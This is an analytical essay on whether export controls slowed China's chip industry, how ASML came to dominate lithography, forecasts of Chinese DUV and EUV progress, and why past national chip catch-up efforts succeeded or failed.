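### Did the controls slow China or spur it?

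The evidence that export controls slowed China is strongest for processors. SMIC ordered an EUV machine in 2018 and never received it. SMIC came within about three years of TSMC at 7 nm, which is possible without EUV, then fell further behind in the generations where TSMC relies on EUV. Losing access to TSMC also set back Huawei's phone processors. TSMC made the Kirin 9000 in 2020 with a 5 nm process that was denser than the one SMIC used for the Kirin 9030 five years later.

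SMIC might have fallen behind even with EUV machines, though probably by less. GlobalFoundries and UMC stopped developing more advanced chips at about the same point without facing export controls, and Samsung has had EUV for years and still struggles with yields.

*Innovation under Pressure* argues that the controls spurred China, and that the October 2022 rules were "rocket fuel" for Chinese makers of chipmaking machines. Chinese factories had preferred foreign machines, which worked better, but the rules forced the factories to try domestic ones. The argument is convincing for machines but less so for chips, because the Big Fund and its 14 nm target predate the Huawei listing by five years.

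The controls did help SMIC by bringing it Huawei's business. Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers, and the only one for TSMC's first EUV process. After 2020 it had to order advanced chips elsewhere, and SMIC could hardly have won such a rich and demanding customer from TSMC in open competition. SMIC is now licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group on the government's orders, according to Ahmad and Wagner, so more than one Chinese company will know how to make 7 nm chips.

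The controls have therefore probably made China's best processors worse than they would have been, and its chip industry less dependent on foreign suppliers. They have had less effect on flash memory, where YMTC kept advancing after it lost American suppliers. But YMTC still had its American machines and could buy others from Japan, so its progress is weak evidence of how it would manage under the MATCH Act, which would restrict both servicing and Japanese sales.

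## Are leads in chipmaking machines harder to overturn?

China's most advanced chips still depend on ASML's lithography machines. The company has a monopoly in EUV machines and had 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines in 2024, according to figures in the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. This lead may not be permanent, since lithography changed leaders three times before ASML became so dominant.

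### Three changes of leader

Perkin-Elmer, an American optics company, was the leading maker of lithography machines in the mid-1970s. Older machines pressed the mask against the wafer, which damaged both. Perkin-Elmer's Micralign, introduced in 1973, projected the pattern from a distance instead.

In 1978 another American company, GCA, began selling the stepper, which prints one small area of the wafer, moves the wafer a step and prints the next. A lens that covers only a small area can print finer detail, so chipmakers switched to steppers and Perkin-Elmer lost its lead.

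Nikon, the Japanese camera maker, built its first stepper for the VLSI Project and began selling steppers in 1980. It passed GCA in the mid-1980s, and Canon also became a major supplier. Nikon made its own lenses, while GCA bought lenses from the German company Zeiss and had persistent trouble with quality and service. Nikon was also closest to the Japanese memory makers, customers who were then building more factories than anyone else. SEMATECH later helped GCA develop better machines, but by then most chipmakers had committed to Japanese ones, and GCA closed in 1993.

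ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture between Philips and a Dutch equipment maker, and took over a stepper that Philips had developed. It was well behind at first. According to the AI Futures Project, its first DUV machine came in 1991, three years after Nikon's. ASML passed Nikon in sales in about 2002, helped by a new design that measured one wafer while printing another. This took about 18 years, longer than the Japanese or Samsung needed in memory but less than TSMC needed in logic.

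Immersion then turned ASML's lead into a near-monopoly. A standard formula gives the narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure:

**narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture**

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25 for a repeating pattern. In air the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, but the water in an immersion machine raises that limit. With k at 0.3, the formula gives:

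| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Narrowest line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 62 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |

Around 2000 the industry was preparing to move from 193 nm light to 157 nm light, which needed new lens materials. Burn Lin, an engineer at TSMC, argued in 2002 that adding water to 193 nm machines would work better. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, about two years before Nikon, and Canon never became a significant supplier of immersion machines.

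### Why EUV ended the contest

EUV light is much harder to work with. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine must operate in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors instead of lenses. Lasers produce the light by hitting molten tin 50,000 times a second. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, the optics, the mask and the vacuum environment each took about ten years of research and gradual improvement. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers.

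Commercial development began in 1997 with EUV LLC, an American consortium led by Intel. American national laboratories did much of the research. The government let ASML join in 1999 but kept Nikon out, because officials still saw Japan as the main threat to the American chip industry. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, shipped demonstration machines from 2006, and began shipping a model for volume production in 2017. Samsung and TSMC put it into commercial use in 2019, 22 years after the consortium began.

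Few companies could afford such a long wait. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of ASML for €3.85 billion and promised another €1.38 billion for research. Any rival to ASML would have needed the same three companies as customers.

ASML also secured its suppliers through ownership and exclusive contracts. It owns 24.9% of Carl Zeiss SMT, the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the mirrors and works exclusively with ASML, and in 2013 it bought Cymer, which makes light sources. Its contracts forbid core suppliers to provide EUV components to anyone else. A follower therefore has to reproduce the suppliers' work as well as ASML's, and some of those suppliers were world leaders in their fields before EUV existed.

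Nikon built an experimental EUV machine in the late 2000s but never sold one for production. Canon turned to nanoimprint, which presses a pattern into a coating on the wafer like a stamp. Both companies had lost much of their income from advanced machines to ASML's immersion models, just as developing EUV required more spending than ever.

ASML's lead in EUV lithography seems partly self-reinforcing, since its success with immersion lithography brought it the customers and money for EUV. But the American government's decision to keep Nikon out of the EUV consortium also mattered, and nobody knows whether Nikon would have succeeded inside it. ASML's monopoly has also faced less competition than its length suggests, because after the Japanese firms gave up, no well-funded rival tried to make EUV machines until China did.

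### A forecast based on ASML's history

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, and The Substrate published an estimate of when China could replace ASML's machines. They chose two milestones: large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips with Chinese immersion DUV machines, and of 5 nm chips with Chinese EUV machines. A working machine or a few working chips would not count.

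They estimated each date in two ways. The industry method starts with the year China began work on a technology and adds the time the world's chip industry took to get from first work to commercial use. The machine method matches China's best current machine with an older ASML machine, then adds the time ASML and its customers took to get from that point to commercial use.

For DUV, the machine method starts with a 28 nm prototype that SMIC was testing in 2025. Its maker, Yuliangsheng, is a Shanghai company with links to Huawei. The forecasters judged the prototype to be roughly equal to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML brought out a machine capable of 7 nm in 2015, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production with immersion machines in 2018. The calculation is then:

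- Earlier date: 2025 + (2015 − 2007) = 2033
- Later date: 2025 + (2018 − 2007) = 2036

The other calculations work in the same way:

| Milestone | Method | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with Chinese DUV | Industry | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| 7 nm with Chinese DUV | Machine | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| 5 nm with Chinese EUV | Industry | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
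| 5 nm with Chinese EUV | Machine | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

The starting years in the industry method are debatable. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's older lithography firm, opened in 2002 and sold its first, simpler type of DUV machine in 2011. For EUV, the count could start in 2015, with the Made in China 2025 plan, or in 2021, when Huawei took a central role. That choice accounts for the entire six-year range for EUV.

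Matching Chinese machines to ASML's is no more exact. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes the Chinese EUV prototype that the forecasters compared with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. If ASML's first prototype of 2001 is the better match, the same method adds 19 years to 2025 and gives 2044.

A follower may also move faster than the leader did. Samsung needed seven years for memory generations that had taken Japanese firms about twelve. If China covered ASML's path in seven-twelfths of the time, the machine method would give 2030 or 2031 for DUV and 2032 or 2033 for EUV. But Samsung could buy the same machines as its rivals, while China has to make machines that others refuse to sell. SMEE's record is another reason not to assume such speed. It had a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011, 13 years after ASML sold its first machine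 of that type, and has sold very few since.

The forecasters treat their dates as a starting point and list reasons to expect China to be faster:

- It knows which approaches worked for ASML and can skip the dead ends, such as making EUV light from xenon instead of tin.
- It can hire former ASML employees, steal trade secrets, buy second-hand parts and take apart the DUV machines it already owns.
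- The state will pay for work that has no immediate commercial return, and demand for AI chips is far greater than the demand ASML first served.
- AI may speed up software, simulation and experiments.
- A different light source, such as the particle accelerator that Tsinghua University is studying, might work.

They also give reasons to expect China to be slower:

- Chinese chipmakers prefer ASML's machines whenever they can get them, so domestic machines get little testing in real production.
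- SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers have less experience than the firms that helped ASML, and may find it harder to tell whether a fault comes from the lithography machine or another step.
- Export controls limit the other advanced machines needed to test a lithography machine properly.
- Chinese suppliers are less experienced, and even for DUV they provide less than 1% of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer.
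- Turning a working EUV machine into one that makes money is slow and extremely expensive.

They don't say how many years each factor is worth. Several of the advantages help most with building a prototype, and the machine method already starts from a prototype. The main obstacles come later, when a factory has to run the machine all day and get good chips from it. The dates in the table therefore seem reasonable for EUV. For DUV, the earlier end of the range looks more likely, because the Chinese state can order factories to do the testing that SMEE's machines never got.

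### The machines that arrived in July

About a month after the forecast, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, named Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group as a new Chinese manufacturer. The state-owned company was established in 2023 and had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Aishengna reportedly planned to make about five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

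ASML's shares fell sharply. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted the news with the forecast, which was "barely a month old".

The reports show that China can build an immersion machine and get a large chipmaker to try one. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its factory, but that is no longer true.

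They do not refute the forecast, which is about making 7 nm chips commercially and at scale. ASML shipped its first immersion machine 14 years before TSMC reached that milestone. The forecasters had also included Yuliangsheng's prototype and its reported target of mass production by 2027 in their calculation. They expected its 2027 machine to resemble ASML's 2009 model. If Aishengna reached that level in 2026 instead, the machine method would give 2032 to 2035, only a year earlier than before.

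Aishengna's targets are also small. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts ASML's output at roughly 130 immersion machines a year, so the targets of five and 20 machines are less than 4% and about 15% of that. Even if Aishengna meets both, it will have made 25 machines by the end of 2027, compared with the about 180 DUV machines China imported between 2021 and 2024.

The machines are probably also much less productive. ASML's best immersion model processes 330 wafers an hour and aligns one layer with the next to within 2.5 nm. Aishengna has published neither figure. Alignment matters especially at 7 nm, where DUV machines need multipatterning. JP Morgan's analysts noted in July that volume manufacturing depends on reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

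Production may be moving faster than the July reports suggested. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines. In September the Financial Times reported a target of 12 by the end of the year, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). That report named Yuliangsheng as the maker, so the two targets may cover the same machines under different names, and adding them could count machines twice.

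It is less clear what SMIC is doing with the machines. TrendForce describes tests on simpler chips, while Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative* reports that SMIC is using multipatterning to make 7 nm chips. Both accounts draw on the Financial Times, and they could both be right if SMIC is running more than one kind of test. Neither describes commercial production, for which SMIC still relies on ASML.

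Huawei has been organising the work. It invests in component makers and helps get their products into factories. In Stanciuc (2026), *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan compares this role to project management. China had supported separate suppliers for years, but no one had coordinated them. Huawei can coordinate them because it is also a customer for the finished chips, much as TSMC, Intel and Samsung were customers for ASML.

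The lenses are still a problem. Yuliangsheng's machines reportedly contain Zeiss lenses, though Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may have come from the second-hand market, which could supply a few machines but hardly 100 a year. Tom's Hardware also reports that many critical components come from Japan and that delays in getting parts limited production in 2026.

In November SMEE showed new lithography machines and said that more than 90% of the key components in its front-end models, which print circuits on the wafer, were Chinese (DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026)). This would be real progress, but the percentage doesn't show how far SMEE still depends on foreign suppliers. If the lens is among the imported components, a foreign government can still stop production by blocking that one part.

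The Swiss bank UBS is more optimistic about China's progress in DUV than the AI Futures Project. It expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years (2028 to 2031), according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The two forecasts are compatible if UBS means that China will make many machines by then, since factories would still need time to reach 7 nm with them. The two largely agree about EUV. UBS doubts that China will have a viable machine within a decade and puts China's technology about where ASML's was in 2004, 15 years before ASML's EUV machines entered mass production. If China took as long from 2026, its machines would enter mass production in 2041.

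UBS based the comparison on patents for light sources and lasers, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. This may overstate China's progress, because its researchers have had more trouble with optics.

### The EUV prototype

Former ASML engineers finished China's EUV prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but Reuters reported in December 2025 that it had not made a working chip. The engineers work under false names, and some recruits from abroad received signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The prototype uses parts from old ASML machines and, according to Reuters' sources, from Nikon and Canon machines.

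The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Both dates are consistent with a forecast of commercial production in the late 2030s. ASML had machines that were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019.

Reuters' sources blame the optics for most of the prototype's lag. The Changchun Institute of Optics directed EUV light through the machine, but its optics still need a lot of work. Zeiss's mirrors take months to make, and China has not found another supplier of the same quality.

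The light source is also too weak. The coating on a wafer needs a certain amount of light, so a source with half the power takes about twice as long to expose it. ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts, according to Tom's Hardware, while a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100. Another team, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, but a commercial source needs about 5.5%.

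In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source of just over 15 watts, with 90% domestic components, and said it needed three to five years to commercialise it (Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). An exposure at 15 watts would take about 40 times as long as one at 600 watts, if both companies measure power in the same way. Langdao Silex has built only the light source, without the mirrors and moving stages of a complete machine.

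Ahn Jin-ho, who studies EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. He told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that China announced an advanced DUV machine some years ago but that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Huawei's Richard Yu acknowledged in October that China still relies on DUV while its researchers work on EUV, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026).

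### Other machines are easier to replace

Lithography is an exception among China's chipmaking machines. Domestic suppliers' overall share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to China's semiconductor industry association, whose figures appear in van Gerven (2026), *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*. The share differs greatly by type of machine:

| Type of machine | Domestic share in 2025 |
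|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | more than 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | about 25% |
| Lithography | about 18% |
| EUV lithography | 0% |

Most of the 18% is machines for older chips and for packaging, so it is weak evidence of China's ability to print advanced circuits. Accounts also differ on whether the overall 35% refers to machines that factories bought that year or to all the machines they use. Purchases seem more likely, because factories keep machines for many years and the share of all machines in use could hardly rise ten points in one year.

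The association's figure may also be too high. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* estimates that the domestic share was 23.2% in 2025, up from 8% in 2021, and projects 39% by 2030. By either count, Chinese toolmakers are gaining quickly. Naura, whose products include etching and deposition machines, became the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker in 2025, ahead of the American firm KLA.

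Export controls partly explain why China has caught up more in some types of machine than in others. They blocked China from buying many American etching and deposition machines, but it could still buy some of ASML's immersion machines, so its factories had little reason to risk a Chinese substitute for those. The MATCH Act would end those purchases, which would hurt SMIC at first but would also give Aishengna the committed customers that SMEE lacked.

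ASML can probably afford to lose those sales. China's share of its system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 and 14% in the second quarter of 2026, yet in July the company raised its revenue forecast for the year. ASML therefore still has plenty of money to improve its machines while Chinese firms try to catch up.

The Chinese government now reportedly requires chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers. The rule helps domestic lithography less than it seems to, because a factory can meet it without buying any Chinese lithography machines. If lithography takes a quarter of the equipment budget, for example, the factory can spend that quarter entirely on ASML machines as long as at least two-thirds of its other equipment spending goes to Chinese suppliers.

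## Why did some attempts succeed and others fail?

Histories of the chip industry concentrate on Japan, Korea and Taiwan because each overtook a leader. The Soviet Union, East Germany, Western Europe and Malaysia also tried to catch up, with government money, and none reached first place. An explanation of why some attempts succeeded must also account for why these did not.

### The Soviet Union and East Germany

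In 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev met Joseph Berg and Philip Staros, two American engineers who had defected, to discuss a Soviet counterpart to Silicon Valley. The new centre was in Zelenograd, a closed suburb of Moscow. According to Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, scientists there mostly copied technology smuggled out of California, so they remained behind the companies they wanted to overtake.

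The Soviet lag in copying Intel's processors grew from about four years to about seven. Intel introduced the 8080 in 1974, and Soviet copies reached production in the late 1970s. Copies of the more powerful 8086, which Intel introduced in 1978, reached production in the mid-1980s.

Soviet engineers also lacked the best machines. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their bans on strategic exports to communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The bans covered advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Smugglers got some machines through, but the manufacturers sent nobody to install or repair them. According to Freethink, the CIA made sure that many of the American chips that reached Zelenograd were faulty.

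In an interview with Freethink, the historian Chris Miller puts more weight on the market. Chipmakers need very large sales to pay for research. American firms had a vast civilian market, while chipmakers in Zelenograd sold mainly to the Soviet military.

Reliance on military customers cannot fully explain Zelenograd's failure, because American chipmakers relied on them too. In 1965 the American military bought 72% of all integrated circuits, according to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024). American firms learned to mass-produce chips on those orders, then sold them to computer makers around the world, while Zelenograd could sell only to the communist bloc. The American military also required its contractors to share technology, which helped new firms enter the industry.

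Nobody can reliably say what the Soviet effort cost, because planners set prices and much of the budget was secret. Zelenograd lost its main customer when the Soviet Union collapsed, about 30 years after the project began.

East Germany made microelectronics a national priority in 1977. It spent roughly 14 billion marks on the programme in the second half of the 1980s, a huge sum for a country of fewer than 17 million people. Its agents bought embargoed machines and chip designs through front companies. In September 1988 engineers presented the country's leader, Erich Honecker, with a working one-megabit memory chip. Toshiba had been mass-producing such chips since about 1986, so by this measure East Germany was only two or three years behind.

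That comparison overstates East Germany's progress, because the country never made the 1M chip in volume. Even the older 256K chip cost about 530 East German marks to make, while the world price was about 5 West German marks. At the exchange rate in the state's own foreign-trade accounts, a little over four East German marks to one West German mark, the East German chip was more than 20 times as expensive. The programme ended in 1990, when Germany reunified.

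### Western Europe and Malaysia

Western Europe faced no embargo. In 1984 Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands began the Mega project, with help from their governments. Siemens was to make 1M and 4M DRAM, and Philips a 1M version of the faster SRAM. The project cost well over a billion dollars, most of it the companies' own money. Siemens licensed Toshiba's 1M design to save time, and had the chip in production about two years after Toshiba. The gap was smaller for the 4M chip.

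A larger European programme called JESSI followed in 1989, with a planned budget of about $4 billion over eight years. Philips gave up its part of the memory work in 1990, and Siemens turned to IBM for help with the 64M chip. Siemens later spun off its chip business, which then spun off its memory division as Qimonda. Qimonda became insolvent in 2009. European engineers had come within about a year of the leaders, but their companies never sold enough memory to pay for keeping up.

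In 1985 Malaysia set up a public research institute, MIMOS, modeled on Taiwan's ITRI. The chipmaker Silterra came out of MIMOS in 2000 and cost more than $1 billion. It began only a few years behind the leading foundries, but 20 years later its best processes were still at around 110 nm, a size the leaders had reached soon after Silterra opened. In 2021 the state's investment fund sold the company for about $65 million.

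Thorbecke blames Malaysian politics. The government favoured indigenous citizens, most of them Malays, over Malaysians of Chinese and Indian descent. It passed over Loh Kin Wah, a managing director at Qimonda, when choosing a head for Silterra. It also withheld grants from promising electronics firms because of who led them, and kept supporting favoured firms that performed badly.

Thorbecke also argues that Korea and Taiwan did better because both faced a military threat, which united officials, managers and workers behind economic growth. The Soviet and East German failures count against this idea, because both governments also believed they were in a struggle for survival, and that belief did not help them make cheap chips. Thorbecke's point about exports is more useful. Korea cut off credit to firms that failed to export, while Malaysia had no such test.

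### The trouble with studying only winners

Suppose ten countries set up state chip institutes and two of them succeed. A study of only those two would find that every success had a state institute, even though eight of the ten attempts failed.

Historians of the chip industry can easily credit a success to something that failed attempts also had. ITRI no longer seems to explain Taiwan's rise once one compares it with MIMOS. Developing two generations of memory at once doesn't seem to explain the success of Japan and Samsung either, because Siemens did that too. Shin sees the same weakness in the work of Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian who studied how Germany and Russia industrialised after Britain. Gerschenkron argued that countries starting late succeed by building very large plants, with banks or the state supplying the capital. Shin writes that this argument cannot explain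 the countries that failed, because Gerschenkron drew it from countries that had caught up.

Goldberg and colleagues conclude from their history of the industry that government support was critical to its growth. They may be right, but every country they discuss supported its chipmakers, including those that fell short. Measuring the effect of support would require cases without it.

### The learning curve

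Economists have a more exact account of why chipmakers that are ahead tend to stay ahead. When a factory starts making a new chip, as much as 90% of the output may be faulty. Engineers find the causes one by one, and the faulty share can eventually fall below 10%. Unit costs fall with it. The usual formula is:

**unit cost = A × E^(−b)**

E is the experience the firm has gained from production so far, A is the cost when E equals one, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each time experience doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, this factor is 0.80, so each doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

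*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) provides the standard estimates of how quickly memory chip makers cut their costs as they gained experience. It uses quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering DRAM from the 4K chip to the 16M. No firm published its costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares, assuming that firms with larger shares had lower costs. They found that costs fell by about 20% on average with each doubling of cumulative output, and that Japanese firms learned no faster than others.

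They also asked whose production a firm learns from. A chip made by a rival taught a firm about 0.3 times as much as one it made itself, whether the rival was at home or abroad. Experience is therefore approximately:

**E = own output + 0.3 × all other firms' output**

Learning from other firms' production makes a large difference to a follower. Suppose a leader has made 10% of the world's output of some chip and a follower has made 2%. Each chip made by another firm counts as 0.3 of a firm's own, so the leader's experience is 10 + 0.3 × 90, or 37, and the follower's is 2 + 0.3 × 98, or 31.4. The leader has made five times as many chips but has only 1.18 times the experience, so the follower's costs are just 5% higher. If the follower learned nothing from other firms, its costs would be about two-thirds higher.

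Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge travelled. It can spread when engineers change jobs or companies form joint ventures, and an embargo can stop much of this. Zelenograd could take apart an American chip to see its design, but could not learn from the chip how the factory had raised its yield. Zelenograd's costs were probably much closer to the case without spillovers.

The 20% estimate is less certain than it appears. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall over time as well as with output, the average rate hardly changed, but the rate for the 1M chip dropped to about 1%. For that chip, the data cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of time. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, which also uses data on DRAM makers, finds weaker learning when it accounts for firms making several products at once, and finds that firms learn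 most at the beginning of a chip's life.

### When a new generation restarts the curve

A leader's experience protects it only as long as that experience remains useful. The table shows a follower's cost as a multiple of the leader's, assuming a learning rate of 20% and no spillovers. The leader has made 64 million of the old chip when the follower makes its first million. Both then switch to a new chip and each make a million a month, but the follower starts three months later.

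| Stage | Leader's output of that chip | Follower's output of that chip | Follower's cost if experience starts again | Follower's cost if all experience carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old chip | 64 million | 1 million | 3.8 times | 3.8 times |
| New chip, first month | 4 million | 1 million | 1.6 times | 3.1 times |
| New chip, a year later | 16 million | 13 million | 1.07 times | 1.7 times |

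The follower goes from having no chance to being competitive within about a year if experience resets to zero, but it is still far behind if all the experience carries over.

A new generation of memory chips in the 1970s and 1980s was closer to a fresh start. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation clearly lowered costs in the next in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K and from 256K to 1M. Consistent with this, seven new firms entered DRAM with the 64K chip while five left, and four entered with the 256K chip while three left.

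They concluded that a country which wins one generation of chips through subsidies will soon lose the benefit. Yet Japan stayed in front from the 64K chip to the 4M. If factory experience helped so little from one generation to the next, something else must have kept Japan ahead, most likely the money to keep investing.

Foundries seem to differ, since their experience carries over from one process node to the next. Goldberg and colleagues found this using data for 2004 to 2019, and a 2026 revision of their paper puts the learning rate at about 22%. Their data identify each foundry's country but not the foundry itself, so they treat each country as one firm. Some of what looks like learning within TSMC could therefore be TSMC and its Taiwanese neighbours learning from each other. If the result holds, a new generation helps followers less now than it helped Samsung in 1990.

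Followers also have to pay more to take part. A new generation of chips may wipe out the advantage of the leader's experience, but a follower still needs a new factory, which Bown and Wang (2024) put at about $20 billion.

### Protecting the home market

A closed home market can help a firm export when production has a learning curve. Guaranteed sales at home give the firm experience, which lowers the cost of what it sells abroad. Baldwin and Krugman tried to measure this effect for the 16K memory chip in *Market Access and International Competition* (1986).

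The model simplified the industry to six identical American firms and three identical Japanese ones. Costs were set so that each firm would just break even at the prices and sales of 1978 to 1983. By this estimate, American firms' costs would have been about 6% lower than those of Japanese firms with the same output. American firms sold much less in Japan than elsewhere, and a hidden tariff of 26% would explain the difference.

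When Baldwin and Krugman removed the tariff from the model, no Japanese firm entered the market. Without protected sales at home, each would have made fewer chips, which would have raised its costs and reduced its sales further. A seventh American firm took their place. Prices fell in both countries, so protection had cost Japanese buyers more than it brought Japanese chipmakers. A trade war with tariffs of 100% on both sides left both countries worse off.

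The result that no Japanese firm enters is too strong to take literally, and Baldwin and Krugman call their work preliminary. Learning is so steep in their model that it has room for nine firms only if they compete much less aggressively than is plausible. They also assumed that firms learn only from their own production. Irwin and Klenow later found evidence that firms learn from rivals too, which would make protection matter less. The calculation also covers only one generation of chips, so it leaves out whatever Japan gained from being ready for the 64K chip.

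Protecting the home market can help chipmakers catch up, but it isn't enough. Soviet chipmakers in Zelenograd failed despite having one of the best-protected home markets in the world. Protection helped Japanese firms because they used the experience they gained at home to sell abroad, where customers could refuse bad chips.

### Windows of opportunity

Learning curves explain why leaders are hard to catch, but not why they sometimes lose. Lee and Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, compared six industries, from steel to wine, and argue that followers overtake when a *window of opportunity* opens and they respond better than the leader does. They describe three kinds:

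- A technology window opens when a new technology makes the leader's experience less valuable.
- A demand window opens when new customers appear or a slump makes it cheaper to enter.
- A policy window opens when a government changes the rules in the follower's favour.

Leaders may miss the change because they stick with the technology they have mastered, which still earns them good money (the *incumbent trap*). Motorola, for example, kept investing in analogue mobile phones after digital ones had begun to spread.

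It is easy to find windows in the history of chips. CMOS circuits opened one for Japan, and smartphones opened one for TSMC. The 1986 trade agreement opened one for Korea, and Irwin and Klenow estimate that it affected Japanese makers of 64K and 256K chips about as much as a 25% rise in their costs would have done. But in each of the following cases a second follower had much the same opportunity and got nowhere near first place:

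| Kind of window | What changed | Who overtook | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | The 4M chip needed a new kind of memory cell | Samsung | Siemens |
| Demand | Chip designers without factories needed foundries | TSMC | Silterra |
| Policy | The 1986 agreement raised DRAM prices | Samsung | Taiwan's memory makers |

A window of opportunity is therefore not enough. Lee and Malerba would agree, since their theory also depends on how firms respond. But this lets the theory explain either result, because a success can be attributed to a good response to a window, and a failure to a poor response or the lack of a window. Chip technology and demand are always changing, so a historian who knows the result can nearly always find a window just before it.

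Lee and Malerba also admit that the incumbent trap may be recognizable only in hindsight. New technology often costs more and works less well at first, so a leader may be sensible to decline it. Intel's refusal to make the iPhone's processor looked reasonable given its sales forecast at the time.

The theory is more useful when it makes claims that can be checked. Lee and Malerba cite the idea that slumps favour challengers, because weak firms fail and equipment becomes cheap. Samsung gained from the mid-1980s slump as a challenger, but it also gained from the 2001 and 2008 slumps as the leader, so slumps seem to favour whichever firms have money. The incumbent trap also fits only some cases. It fits the American firms that stayed with NMOS circuits, but not Intel's 10 nm process or the American 64K chips, which were late because the leaders tried too many new things at once.

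### Foreign technology

Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Governments often helped firms get it. In the 1950s Japan's MITI decided which firms could license American technology, and it forced changes that favoured the Japanese side in 40% of the cases it reviewed. Korea's three chip companies made 22 technology agreements with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985.

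Foreign companies had to be willing to sell their technology. Japanese firms shared much less with Korea than American firms did, because they expected Korea to become a competitor. Japan, Korea and Taiwan were all American allies in the Cold War, which may explain much of the difference between them and China. Until the 2010s China also had little to bargain with, because most of the chips it bought went into products for export, so foreign firms did not need to give up technology to reach Chinese consumers.

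In *How realistic are China's semiconductor ambitions?*, Lee explains why access matters so much in memory. In most industries a newcomer can begin with cheap, simple products. But a new memory chip usually costs no more than the one it replaces, so the older chip is soon almost worthless and a newcomer has to start with nearly the latest technology. Samsung did this with equipment from Japan's Sharp and a circuit design from America's Micron. Lee adds that the technology has to advance predictably so that a follower knows what to aim at next, as DRAM did when each generation simply stored more than the last.

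Goldberg wrote in the Taipei Times that countries such as India are unlikely to succeed without American technology, however much they spend. That is consistent with the record so far, but access alone was not enough for Siemens, Silterra or Taiwan's memory companies to succeed.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the main attempts. "Leader erred" means the leader made a serious mistake during the attempt, whether or not the follower gained from it. For attempts still under way, the third column gives the years so far.

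| Attempt | Start | Years to parity or failure | Foreign machines and know-how | Export markets | Leader erred | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, DRAM | 1970 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passed the United States |
| Nikon, lithography | 1976 | about 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passed GCA |
| Taiwan, logic | 1976 | 42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passed Intel |
| Korea, DRAM | 1983 | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passed Japan's firms |
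| ASML, lithography | 1984 | 18 | Yes | Yes | Not clearly | Passed Nikon |
| United States, all chips | 1986 | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regained first place |
| Soviet Union | 1962 | 30 | Mostly smuggled | Communist bloc | Yes | Failed |
| East Germany | 1977 | 13 | Mostly smuggled | Communist bloc | Yes | Failed |
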